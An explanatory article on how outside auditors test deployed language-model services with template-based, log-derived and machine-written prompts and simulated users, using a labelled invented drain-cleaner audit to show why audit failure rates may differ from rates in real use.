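# Auditing language models with automatically generated prompts across many products, and whether the results reflect real use

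## What a product audit of a language model measures

A language model is a program trained on very large collections of writing to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives, one word or part of a word at a time. A person sends it text, called the prompt, and it returns an answer. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries above Google's search results combine a language model with other software, such as a web search and a set of standing instructions. People ask these services about many things, including what to buy and how to use what they already own. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites the largest published measurement of ChatGPT use, in which requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of conversations in 2025.

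An outside audit is a test by people who did not build the system and cannot see its inner workings. They send it prompts, collect the answers and compare them with a standard. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek more than 2,000 machine-written questions on 10 topics, including running shoes and hotel chains. They extracted the top five recommendations from each answer and found that Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American brands and places. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used 117 questions that real users had typed. They found that ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini.

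On 31 August 2026 the European Union placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, its law on large online services, with extra duties due by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Those duties include independent audits and data access (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

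Auditors automate because there is too much to test. Companies have long employed red teams, staff who attack a system by hand to find its failures, but Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, describe these efforts as sometimes ad hoc, dependent on human creativity and often patchy in coverage. Manual testing also takes too long. If a person needs two minutes to send a question and judge the answer, 20,000 questions take about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work, for one system. By then the company may well have replaced the model, and the auditor may not notice. The ChatGPT website, for example, does not show logged-out visitors which model wrote an answer. Auditors therefore use a program to build the prompts from a list, a script to send them, and a second language model to score the answers.

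From here on, a *product* is the good or service that the prompts ask about, such as a shoe, a medicine or a bank account. The AI service under audit, in the form in which users or developers reach it, is called the *deployed system*, although a service like ChatGPT is also a product to the company that sells it. A *template* is a fixed sentence with one or more slots, such as "Is [product] safe for children?" A *synthetic prompt* is one written entirely by a language model. The *judge model* is the language model that scores or classifies the answers. An *item* is one prompt together with its answer and score, and the *failure rate* is the share of answers that show the fault the auditor is looking for. Some audits therefore involve three language models, one to write the prompts, one to answer them and one to score the answers, and a fault in any of them can affect the result.

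### An invented audit

The following audit never took place, and all its numbers are invented. They stay the same throughout.

An auditor picks 400 consumer products whose labels carry a safety warning. One is a drain cleaner whose main warning is never to mix it with bleach. The auditor writes 10 templates and puts every product into each one, which gives 4,000 prompts. Deployed systems often give different answers to the same question, so a script sends each prompt to one assistant five times, for a total of 400 × 10 × 5 = 20,000 answers.

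An answer counts as a failure if it omits the main safety warning on the product's label. The judge model flags 2,400 answers, or 12% of the total, as failures. The assistant may omit these warnings at a different rate in real use.

### The rate the auditor wants and the rate the auditor gets

What people would like to know is how often the assistant leaves out the warning when its users ask about such products. The requests about which the auditor wants to draw a conclusion are the *target population*. Here they might be all the questions about products with a safety label that users put to the assistant in one month. The quantity wanted is an average over those requests:

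$$F_{\text{use}} = \sum_{r} w(r)\, f(r)$$

The sum runs over the different requests r in the target population. The weight w(r) is the share of the population that request r makes up, and f(r) is the probability that the answer a user receives to it omits the warning. The quantity the auditor computes is an average over the audit's own items:

$$F_{\text{audit}} = \frac{1}{20{,}000} \sum_{i=1}^{20{,}000} s_i$$

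where s_i is 1 if the judge model flagged item i and 0 if it did not.

The two formulas use different weights and average different quantities. The formula for real use weights each request by how often people send it. The audit gives each of its 4,000 prompts a weight of 1/4,000 and anything else people type a weight of zero. The first formula averages f(r), which concerns the answer a user gets, while the audit averages s_i, a judge model's verdict on the answer a script got.

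Three gaps between the audit and real use come from how the audit weights its prompts. First, users word their questions differently. Someone with a blocked sink is unlikely to type the auditor's tidy sentence, even if they have the same worry. Second, ten templates cover only ten questions, while users also ask for comparisons, paste in a list of what is under the sink, or mention drain cleaner while asking about something else. Third, the audit gives an obscure solvent the same weight as a painkiller that millions of people take.

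The average failure rate in an audit can differ widely from the rate in real use. Suppose the model fails in 4% of its answers to nine of the ten templates and in 84% of its answers to the tenth, which asks about using one product with another. The auditor measures an average of 12%, regardless of what users ask. If users send the tenth kind of question in 1% of their requests, and nothing else differs, the failure rate in use is 4.8%. If they send it in half of their requests, the rate is 44%.

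The remaining gaps come from how the answers are collected and scored. Scripts often reach a deployed system through its programming interface, which is meant for software developers, and the answers there can differ from those on the website. A judge model may also overlook a warning in unusual words, or give credit for a vague "use with care". The errors can add up or partly cancel, and the auditor cannot tell which from the 12% alone. With 200,000 answers from the same templates and products, the auditor would know the computed rate more precisely but be no closer to knowing the wanted one.

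*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, formalises part of this problem for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for language models. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error margins because the questions in the set are only a selection, and two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. This distinction helps with the invented audit, but only partly. The universe of questions similar to the ten templates is larger than the audit, but those questions are still in the auditor's style, and most of the users' requests may fall outside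 it.

Three further terms help explain how people can misread a computed rate. A score has *construct validity* if it measures the property it is said to measure. The test behind the 12% only checks whether an answer omits the label's warning, so an answer that repeats the warning and then recommends twice the safe dose passes, while a sensible answer that skips the warning fails. If the auditor published the 12% as a rate of "dangerous advice", somebody would have to argue separately that answers without the warning are more likely to be dangerous. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

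A test has *ecological validity* if behaviour under test conditions matches behaviour in ordinary use. In research on housing discrimination, for example, a volunteer who chooses between imaginary tenants in a laboratory may not choose as a landlord with a flat to let would. *Ethnic and gender discrimination in the private rental housing market in Finland* cites this weakness as the reason scholars turned to field tests, and reports one in which researchers sent written applications to real landlords. Benchmarks for language models also rarely reproduce ordinary use: fewer than 10% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

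*Coverage* is the share of a stated set of cases that the prompts reach, so the figure is meaningless unless the set is named. If the 400 products are all the labelled goods in one hardware shop, the audit covers 100% of the shop's list but an unknown share of what its customers ask. The source of the cases also matters. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Exam writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. In 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, all the test items came from a dataset that was readily available, and in another 27.0% some of them did.

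### Where template tests come from

Social scientists used templates long before language models existed. In a matched-application study, which they call a correspondence study, researchers send employers or landlords written applications that differ in only one relevant trait, such as the ethnic origin a name suggests. *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates*, which pools North American labour-market experiments, dates the method to the 1960s. The method later spread from jobs and housing to markets for goods, and *Do book consumers discriminate against Black, female, or young authors?* lists studies of iPod sales, baseball cards and online car sales.

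*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) is the best-known example. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of actors to interviews, which was expensive, and the actors differed in many small ways and knew what the study was about. Sending résumés instead avoided most of these problems. The researchers made templates from real résumés on two job websites and randomly assigned them White-sounding or African American-sounding names. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with African American-sounding names.

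An early paper in this literature, Lahey and Beasley's *Computerizing audit studies* (2009), named "template bias" as a major concern, because the result of a study built on a handful of résumés may depend partly on those particular résumés. Their remedy was to let a computer vary the text. In the *resume audit experiment computer program*, hosted by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the experimenter writes an outline and sets the probability of each passage. The program draws résumés from the outline, in matched groups if needed, and records every random choice so that the experimenter can rebuild each résumé exactly. Lahey and Beasley's later guide, *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*, discusses the "limited template problem" in terms of external validity, which is whether a finding holds outside the study that produced it.

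In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software only by its inputs and outputs, a practice borrowed from software engineering. They used it to test sentiment classifiers, programs that label a text as positive, negative or neutral, among other software. A CheckList user writes a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" and supplies a list of words for each slot, and the tool generates every combination. Some tests check whether the program gives a known correct label. Others change a detail that should not affect the label, such as a place name, or add a phrase that should push the label in one direction. Each test produces a failure rate. For example, swapping place names changed the label given by Google's commercial classifier in 20.8% of cases.

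In that work, a classifier built on BERT, a research language model, correctly labelled 92.7% of a standard set of film-review sentences but failed on 84.8% of template sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Both figures are correct, but they come from different collections of sentences, a difference that bears directly on product audits.

Researchers have since combined the two traditions. The literature review in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a study that asked ChatGPT for advice about another person, such as whether to buy an item from them, using template prompts that differed only in the person's name.

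Odd templates can distort the results of a product audit more than those of the older designs. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured the difference in callbacks between two kinds of name, and because they sent the same résumé under both, a weak résumé lowered callbacks for both groups. CheckList's users were looking for bugs, and a bug is worth fixing even if the sentence that exposed it is rare. The 12% is an absolute rate, with no comparison group. If one of the ten templates draws one-line answers with no room for a warning, those omissions count toward the failure rate.

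## How a list of products becomes thousands of prompts

The invented audit and much larger ones build their prompts by a similar procedure, shown here with the invented audit's numbers on the right.

```
products  = choose the product list             # 400
templates = write or extract the templates      # 10
contexts  = list personas or background facts   # none, counts as 1

for each product:
    for each template:
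        for each context:
            fill the slots, add the prompt      # 400 × 10 × 1 = 4,000

remove duplicates                               # none found
remove prompts that make no sense               # skipped
save the set and stop changing it               # 4,000
```

The loops are nested, so the counts multiply. If the auditor generated a version of every prompt for each of three personas, such as the parent of a toddler, the set would grow to 12,000 prompts and, at five answers each, 60,000 answers. The auditor would need to write only three more sentences.

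Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) say they took this multiplication further than anyone before them in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They tested whether a language model classifies a sentence differently when only the name in it changes. They put the names of 1,200 companies into about 1,000 templates for each of four tasks, in three languages, and ran the results through 16 models with four versions of the instructions. These roughly 4,000 templates produced about 920 million data points for companies, around half of the 1.9 billion in the whole audit.

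Auditors carry out the procedure in four main ways, which differ mostly in where the wording comes from.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the auditor controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot filling | Hand-written templates and lists of words for the slots | Every combination, or a random sample of them | The exact wording, so that two prompts can differ in one word |
| Templates from chat logs | Messages that users typed, with the topic cut out | Users' phrasing combined with the auditor's topics | The topics, and only slightly the phrasing |
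| Generation from user profiles | Descriptions of types of user, and an instruction to a language model | Synthetic prompts | The profiles and the instruction, and only loosely the wording |
| Adaptive questioning | A goal and a character for a simulated user | Conversations that differ from one system to the next | The simulated user, but not the individual messages |

### Choosing the products

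All four methods start from a list, which determines what the final average covers. For politicians, Elbouanani and colleagues selected the names that appeared most often in a large collection of news articles and balanced them across the political spectrum, which gave 984 names. For companies, they asked the language model GPT-5.1 for 1,200 names, balanced across 10 industries and varied by region and ownership. They checked 200 of these by hand and found no errors.

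A balanced list suits their question of whether models treat some industries worse than others. It suits the invented audit less well, since that auditor wants to estimate a rate in real use. A list from a language model may also leave out the small brands that an assistant knows least about, because the model will probably name companies that come up often in its training text.

### Slot filling

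*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) used slot filling to test 45 language models for eight cognitive biases, which are errors of judgment that psychologists have documented in people. One is anchoring, where a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. The researchers wrote 20 to 40 scenarios by hand for each bias. In one, a person with a [craftsman job] is trying to work out the average weight of a [construction tool].

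A program then filled each template 25 times, which produced 500 to 1,000 scenarios per bias. It filled each slot with words drawn at random from a list made for that slot, or with numbers calculated from rules that could refer to a number already in the scenario. The researchers made five versions of each scenario with increasing detail, for 2,500 to 5,000 prompts per bias. Across all eight biases, 220 templates became 27,500 prompts. The 45 models, many of them run at several settings for randomness, gave 2,887,500 answers in total.

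The alternative to sampling is to use every combination. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) did so in a test for social bias, combining 26 templates with long lists of words for groups of people to produce 460,000 prompts. The drawback is that templates with more slots get more weight. In the invented audit, the tenth template, about using one product with another, has two slots. Filling them with every ordered pair of the 400 products would produce 159,600 prompts, or 98% of the set, while the other nine templates together would produce 3,600.

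To keep the total at 400, the auditor has to choose one partner for each product. This choice also matters, because a prompt about the drain cleaner directly covers the main warning on its label if the partner is bleach, but not if it's washing-up liquid.

The amount of context in a prompt also affects the result. Knipper and colleagues found that more detail reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9%, but increased overattribution by up to 8.8%. Overattribution is the habit of blaming a person's character for what circumstances explain. A product audit could likewise get a different failure rate from the same ten templates if its prompts mentioned a toddler in the house.

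### Templates from chat logs

Slot filling gives the auditor exact control over the wording, but the resulting prompts may not resemble anything a user would write. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) instead took its wording from users to test whether language models lean to one side when people ask for help writing about political issues.

The researchers began with the opening messages of 1.77 million conversations between people and language models, from five existing collections. Filters for language, length and keywords cut these to about 408,000, and GPT-4 picked out 32,100 that related to politics. A program grouped similar messages from this set into 396 clusters, and the researchers discarded spam, very toxic requests and other unsuitable clusters, which left 212 political issues. From the same 32,100 messages, GPT-4 selected the 8,700 that asked for help with writing,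 and four graduate students turned them into templates.

The students replaced the issue with a placeholder, deleted whatever signalled a positive or negative view, and left everything else unchanged, including spelling mistakes. A request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". This produced 5,362 templates, of which 3,916 were distinct. Combining each distinct template with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, gives 3,916 × 212 × 3 = 2,490,576 prompts.

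That was more than the researchers wanted to run, so they reduced the number of templates. They first removed duplicates that differed only in capitals, punctuation or spacing, which left 3,591. They then removed near-copies, which a program finds by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and this left 2,475. From these they drew 1,000 at random, which gave 636,000 prompts. They collected five answers to each prompt from each of eight models, for a total of 25.4 million answers.

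Removing duplicates stops one popular phrase from dominating, but it also discards how often people used each phrase. If 200 people ask for "an essay about" something and one person asks for a haiku, the two templates count equally once duplicates are removed, like the solvent and the painkiller in the invented audit. An auditor who wants to estimate a rate in real use should therefore record how often each phrase occurred before removing duplicates.

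Röttger and colleagues point out that the method behind IssueBench, which isn't about products, would also work for requests for information. An auditor could search the same logs for questions about cleaning products, cut out the product name and keep the rest.

### When the product does not fit the slot

Combining real phrasing with real topics can still produce a prompt that hardly anyone would type. Because IssueBench puts every issue into every template, the full set includes a request for "a very bad and chaotic rap" about the Holocaust. A model may well refuse, and its refusal would count towards its results on the Holocaust.

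Sometimes a filled template makes sense but its grammar is wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates* (2024) gives an example from a test of software that looks for reports of side effects. The template "After taking {drug}, I had {ade}" has slots for a medicine and a side effect. With an antidepressant and "weight gain", it becomes "After taking cymbalta, I had weight gain", where a patient would write "I gained weight". The paper also reports that, because there were few templates, every test case of one type contained the word "problem". A classifier could get those cases right by spotting that word.

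Putting a product name into a template can also change what the question means. "How much [product] should I take?" is a sensible question about a painkiller. With the drain cleaner in the slot, it looks like a poisoning or a suicide threat, and the assistant will probably respond with an emergency number. It is unclear whether the judge model would count that as giving the label's warning. Other prompts, such as "Is children's paracetamol safe for children?", are harmless but pointless. If 5% of the prompts in the invented audit had problems like these, that would be 200 prompts and 1,000 answers, enough to move the 12% figure by up to five percentage points.

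One way to prevent this is to give every gap in a template an instruction about what may go into it, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) does. Another is to use only templates that suit every company on the list and contain no facts specific to one of them, as Elbouanani and colleagues required, so that changing the name cannot make the sentence false.

A third way is to write down what counts as valid input and check each prompt against it. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) automated the first step for software developers by using a language model to list the conditions that an input must meet, based on the developer's instructions. For instructions to label a word's part of speech, one condition was that the input must contain a single word from the sentence. The model added this condition itself, as the developer had never ruled out compounds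 such as "ice cream". An auditor could use the same technique to produce a rule such as "the product must be something people swallow", but should read the rules before applying them.

Filtering also has a cost. People do type strange, misspelt and half-finished questions, and a filter that removes everything odd will remove those too.

### Prompts built from court opinions

Auditors can also take situations from outside records, so each one happened to somebody. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) used court opinions in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. In most US states, only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to another person's particular situation. The researchers collected 65 opinions in which a court ruled on whether somebody had broken this rule, in fields such as immigration and foreclosure.

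They took the facts from each opinion and rewrote them as a first-person account by the person who had sought help. They then wrote three requests for the kind of work that the court had reserved for lawyers. In one Ohio case, a company had drafted a court document for a couple who were about to lose their home. In the first message, the user describes the couple's missed mortgage payments and asks which documents to file. In the next two, the user asks the chatbot to help write the documents and to name further legal authorities to cite. Each case also has its own scoring rules, based on the judge's reasoning.

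The audit combined 65 cases with three requests, each in two versions (with and without the user's location), and ran every prompt three times on 23 models, producing 26,910 answers. The researchers' classifier labeled 58.4% of them as containing advice reserved for lawyers. Naming the location made such advice more common in 21 of the 23 models, by a median of 4.4 percentage points.

In pilot runs some chatbots recognised the cases and named them, so the researchers disguised the details with a careful kind of slot filling. They replaced names, changed sums of money at random within limits, and shifted dates without changing their order. They swapped towns only for others in the same state, because the law varies by state. They then checked by hand that the stories still made sense.

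Court records supply real situations, but Escher and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves and acknowledge that real users would probably phrase their questions differently. Disputes that end in a published opinion are also unlikely to be typical of what people ask a chatbot. For household products, prompts could be based on recall notices or poison centre records, which would also be biased towards cases where something went badly wrong.

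### Questions written from user profiles

Rienecker and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the questions for their audit of brand preferences. Their method, ChoiceEval, starts with nine types of consumer that draw on VALS, a market research scheme that groups people by values and lifestyle instead of age or income. One type looks for low prices, another for new technology, another for ethical and environmental qualities. GPT-4o adapts each type to each topic, then writes questions that such a person might ask while deciding what to buy. The set has 23 questions for each type on each of 10 topics, or 2,070 in total.

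The prompts about airlines, an additional topic whose results the paper doesn't analyse, illustrate the steps. The general type "Performance and Quality" became "Frequent Flyers and Premium Service Seekers", and GPT-4o wrote a question for these travellers about which airline alliances offer the most comprehensive benefits. Another question in the airline set was about which airlines have the best reputation for on-time flights. GPT answered it with some caveats and a numbered list that included comments.

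GPT-4o extracted five recommendations from such an answer five separate times. The names it listed most often formed the final list, which for the question about punctuality was Delta, Alaska, Hawaiian, Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways. A person then merged different names for the same thing, such as "Paris" and "Paris, France".

Besides the general preference for American brands, the researchers found that each assistant strongly favoured particular options. Samsung was among the top five in 97.1% of GPT's answers about smartphones and in all of DeepSeek's. Averaged over the 10 topics, each assistant's most frequent recommendation appeared in 70% to 76% of its answers. For running shoes, GPT recommended American brands about 4.4 times as often as European ones, and DeepSeek about three times as often. Of the ten largest running shoe brands, by the sales figures the researchers cite,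 four are American, three European and three Asian. One exception to the American preference was weekend trips, for which DeepSeek tended to recommend European cities. The researchers ran the audit in March 2025 on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced.

Rienecker and colleagues say their questions are realistic and capture authentic user behaviour. They checked all the questions by hand for correctness, and a reviewer checked the extracted recommendations for 15 questions per topic. But they don't report comparing their questions with ones that people had actually typed. Their claim of realism depends on the consumer research behind the nine types and on how well GPT-4o predicted what such consumers would ask. GPT-4o was also one of the three assistants audited, so in a third of the results the same model wrote the question, answered it and extracted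 the recommendations.

Elbouanani and colleagues made a comparison of this kind. They measured how strongly a model favoured or penalised each name in their synthetic sentences and in real sentences from news articles, social media and other sources, then calculated the correlation between the two. For one large model, Llama-3-70B, the correlation in English ranged from 0.88 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is good evidence that synthetic sentences can show which names a model favours. It is weaker evidence for an audit that reports an absolute rate, as the invented one does, because the correlation would be just as high if every synthetic score were twice the real one. GPT-5.1 had also rewritten the real sentences where necessary to remove details that gave the name away.

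### A second model that plays the user

The methods so far fix the user's messages before the assistant has answered anything. Even Escher and colleagues, whose conversations have three turns, sent the second and third messages regardless of the replies. The extra turns were still informative because, with 22 of the 23 models, the chatbot recommended a lawyer or legal aid less often in its second answer than in its first, by a median of 12.6 percentage points.

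In adaptive questioning, a second language model plays the user and reacts to what the assistant writes. If the assistant recommends the drain cleaner, the simulated user can say they poured bleach down the same sink an hour ago. A fixed list of prompts can't do this, because the remark only makes sense after that recommendation.

Duraj, Yetukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Iterating Toward Better Search*, built such a system at the online marketplace eBay to compare versions of a shopping assistant. They took search terms, many of them from eBay's own logs, and had a language model expand each one into a simulated buyer with a shopping goal, a personality, a tone and a level of patience. One buyer, for example, wants an original Apple Watch band but will consider alternatives that offer better value. Each buyer can search, open a listing or put an item in the cart, and sees only what the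 assistant returns. Impatient buyers give up after four turns and patient ones after ten.

In one version of the assistant, 14 of the 2,011 buyers' conversations (0.7%) received the lowest mark on all four quality measures. Seven of the 14 came from a group of 133 impatient buyers who wanted one exact item and nothing else, a rate of 5.3%. None came from any group of at least 100 patient buyers. An auditor who simulated only patient buyers would have seen almost no failures of this kind.

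This is worrying because simulated users tend to be too patient. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) list unreasonable patience among the known faults of simulated users, along with wordiness and knowledge that a real shopper wouldn't have. They collected 4,146 conversations between paid participants and two clothing recommenders, one deliberately unhelpful, and compared three kinds of simulated shopper with the people. All three fell short of realistic behaviour, but the two that drew on the human conversations, as examples or as training data, adapted to the unhelpful recommender more realistically than the one that worked from written instructions alone.

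Other designs try to control the simulated user's behavior. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), the simulator first chooses an action, such as rejecting an item or asking for a comparison, and then puts it into words. The researchers check that the simulator doesn't contradict its requirements or reveal information too early. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulator writes a short plan before each message, based on the last reply and a planned next move in the conversation.

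Adaptive questioning also changes the last step of the procedure, saving the set of prompts. An auditor with a fixed set can send the same 4,000 prompts to next year's model and compare the results directly. A simulated buyer sends different messages to different assistants, so the auditor instead keeps the buyer's description, the language model that plays the buyer and that model's settings the same. If the company that provides the model withdraws it, the auditor can't repeat the test.

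Escher and colleagues mention a risk of publishing a fixed set of prompts. Later models may be trained on the prompts, and their good results would then partly reflect memorization. Duraj and colleagues kept their buyers and transcripts private, so nobody outside eBay can rerun their comparison.

### Synthetic prompts that behave like templates

Synthetic prompts have no fixed sentence frame, but they may still have some of the weaknesses of templates. When one language model writes all the questions from one instruction and one list of profiles, the questions tend to have a lot in common.

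*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two sets of prompts that language models wrote for thousands of invented personas with two sets written by people. One measure was how much a standard compression program could shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. The human sets shrank by factors of 2.47 and 2.58, and the synthetic ones by 2.84 and 3.20. The synthetic sets were also less diverse on the other four measures, which included repeated phrases and similarity of meaning.

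More detailed personas may not add much variety. In a second experiment, the researchers asked language models to answer creative-writing prompts in the role of a persona, using either a full description, such as a PR manager with insights into press releases for influencers, or just "a PR manager". The answers were about equally varied either way. The experiment tested answers, not questions, but an auditor who adds detail to profiles to get more varied questions should check that it works.

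Removing duplicates can miss questions that ask the same thing in different words. A program that compares spelling would keep both "Which airlines are the most punctual?" and the question about on-time flights in ChoiceEval, because they share few words. Elbouanani and colleagues tried to prevent repetition by having the model generate keywords for different aspects of a task and then write sentences that combine them. An auditor could also have several language models write the questions and check whether the results depend on which model wrote them.

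This affects the interpretation of one of Rienecker and colleagues' findings. The assistants' favourites stayed the same whichever type of consumer was asking, so they inferred that the preferences belong to the assistants and don't depend on the user. But if GPT-4o wrote much the same questions for frugal shoppers as for technology enthusiasts, the assistants would probably give similar answers anyway. Some favourites, such as Samsung for smartphones, are so dominant that similar questions probably don't fully explain the result. To find out how much they contribute, researchers would have to measure how much the nine sets of questions differ, or repeat the audit with questions from real shoppers of each type.

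## How the prompts are run and the answers scored

In the invented audit, a script sends the 4,000 prompts to an assistant. Suppose one prompt asks about using the drain cleaner with bleach. Before scoring the answer as a 1 or a 0 for the failure rate, the auditor has to decide how to reach the assistant, which model to request, whether it may search the web, how many times to repeat the question and how to score the reply. Any of these choices can change the result, so the auditor should save a record of them with every answer.

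| Step | What to log for each answer |
|---|---|
| Sending | Exact prompt, template and product, date and time, place in the running order, number of the repeat |
| Access route | Website, programming interface or search summary; logged in or out |
| Model | Name requested, name returned with the answer, settings, standing instructions |
| Search | Whether search was available, whether the assistant used it, pages found, pages cited |
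| Location and history | Country of the internet connection, language, time zone, any earlier messages |
| Answer | Full text, screenshot if it came from a website, errors, retries, whether the text breaks off |
| Extraction | Product names as written and in standard form, version of the name list |
| Scoring | Judge model and version, exact instructions, verdict |

Saving all this takes little effort, but it can be impossible to recover later. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, didn't save the model names returned with the answers in September 2025. A year later, the only evidence of which models had been used was the old code and some billing records, and OpenAI's records no longer went back that far.

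### Website or programming interface

Consumers mostly use language models through a website or an app. A script can imitate them by controlling a browser, but this is awkward at scale, and the auditor can see little of how the website produced an answer. Many audits use a programming interface instead because it lets the auditor choose the model and fix its settings.

In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested whether one route can replace the other. They took 117 questions from public chat logs, with a median length of eight words, and kept the original spelling. They sent each question three times to each of five places: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the programming interfaces of both, and Google Search, which sometimes shows a written summary called an AI Overview above its results. Of these 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced an answer. Nearly all the missing answers were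 from Google Search, where the researchers could recover a summary from only 134 of 351 searches.

The consumer services differed sharply in tone. As mentioned earlier, the rate of first-person preferences was 79% for ChatGPT, 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Among answers that recommended something, ChatGPT called a product the best in 73%, Gemini in 43% and AI Overviews in 48%.

To compare the website with the API, the researchers sent each question to the API as soon as they had captured the website's answer, usually within a fifth of a second. They measured the overlap between the sources shown with the two answers by dividing the number of web domains that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. The two answers had no domain in common in 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs and 43.4% of the Gemini pairs.

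Even when the researchers repeated a question on the same website, usually a couple of hours later, the sources overlapped by only 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. Compared with this baseline, switching to the programming interface roughly halved the overlap.

The kinds of source also differed, with ChatGPT's programming interface citing manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often and its website citing technology magazines more often. If the same were true of household products, the programming interface might repeat the label's warning more often than the website, because manufacturers publish their own warnings. An auditor who used only the programming interface would then understate the failure rate for consumers.

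The study can't show why the routes differ. The Gemini website displayed the name of its default model, so the researchers could request the same one through the programming interface. The logged-out ChatGPT website didn't display a model name, but when asked, the chatbot replied that it was GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers used that model, though they couldn't verify the answer. Some of the difference may come from a different model, and some from search settings or other software that the companies don't document. Whatever the cause, an auditor who wants to know what consumers see has to collect answers from the service consumers use. The comparison also covers only sources, so it doesn't show whether the recommendations or safety warnings differ.

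The distinction also matters for the audits that the Digital Services Act now requires of ChatGPT. The European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine", a category for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the resulting duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users. According to an official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, the company must undergo an independent audit at least once a year and pay for it. The detailed rules, also on EUR-Lex, define the auditor as an organisation that the audited company has hired.

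These audits check whether the company complies with the law, so they don't replace outside audits like the invented one. Outsiders may benefit more from the duty to give access to data, though a document from the Council of the EU limits that access to vetted researchers.

### Models that change under the same name

A yearly audit is most useful if the service stays much the same between audits. Facchini's study, published in November 2026, tested that stability with a task unrelated to shopping. A language model read a startup's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's university and name, using the name to signal gender and origin. Each of the 216 combinations ran 25 times per model. Facchini made 248,400 calls in three rounds, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. The last round,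 five weeks after the second, added five pitches to the original one.

By the second round, Google and Mistral had each retired one of the four original models, and the company hosting a third, DeepSeek's, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. OpenAI still offered the fourth, GPT-4.1, under a name that included its release date. Auditors choose dated versions because they expect them to stay the same.

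Facchini sent GPT-4.1 the same prompts as a year earlier and found different preferences. Founders from elite universities still received more money, but their advantage had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. An advantage for founders with French names had fallen from 0.30 to zero. Five weeks later, in the October round, the elite advantage was almost unchanged at 0.38.

The evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for any single change. The nine effects differed significantly between the years in a joint test (p = 0.005), but none of the nine changes was significant on its own in the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent observations. Because the model names are missing, it's not certain that GPT-4.1 wrote the 2025 answers.

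A provider can alter a model's safety filters, hardware or default settings, or replace the model entirely, without changing the name that customers request. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its changelog, but Facchini notes that the answers themselves contain no notice of such changes. An auditor should therefore save the provider's change notices as well as the model name returned with each answer.

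Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every round, but the size and form of the advantage varied. DeepSeek's older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,400 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. Anyone who repeated the audit and compared only the size of the investments would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

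Three rounds are too few to establish how long an audit remains valid. Within five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1 had clearly changed, with its elite advantage rising from 0.71 to 0.88, while three other models showed no reliable change. Providers don't promise a year's stability, and the notice they say they will give before retiring a model ranges from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model in the study, under policies that set six. OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety and compliance.

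Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, instead of at fixed intervals. In the invented audit, the auditor should report the 12% with a date and a model name. The auditor could also resend a few hundred of the prompts each month to notice large changes without repeating the whole audit.

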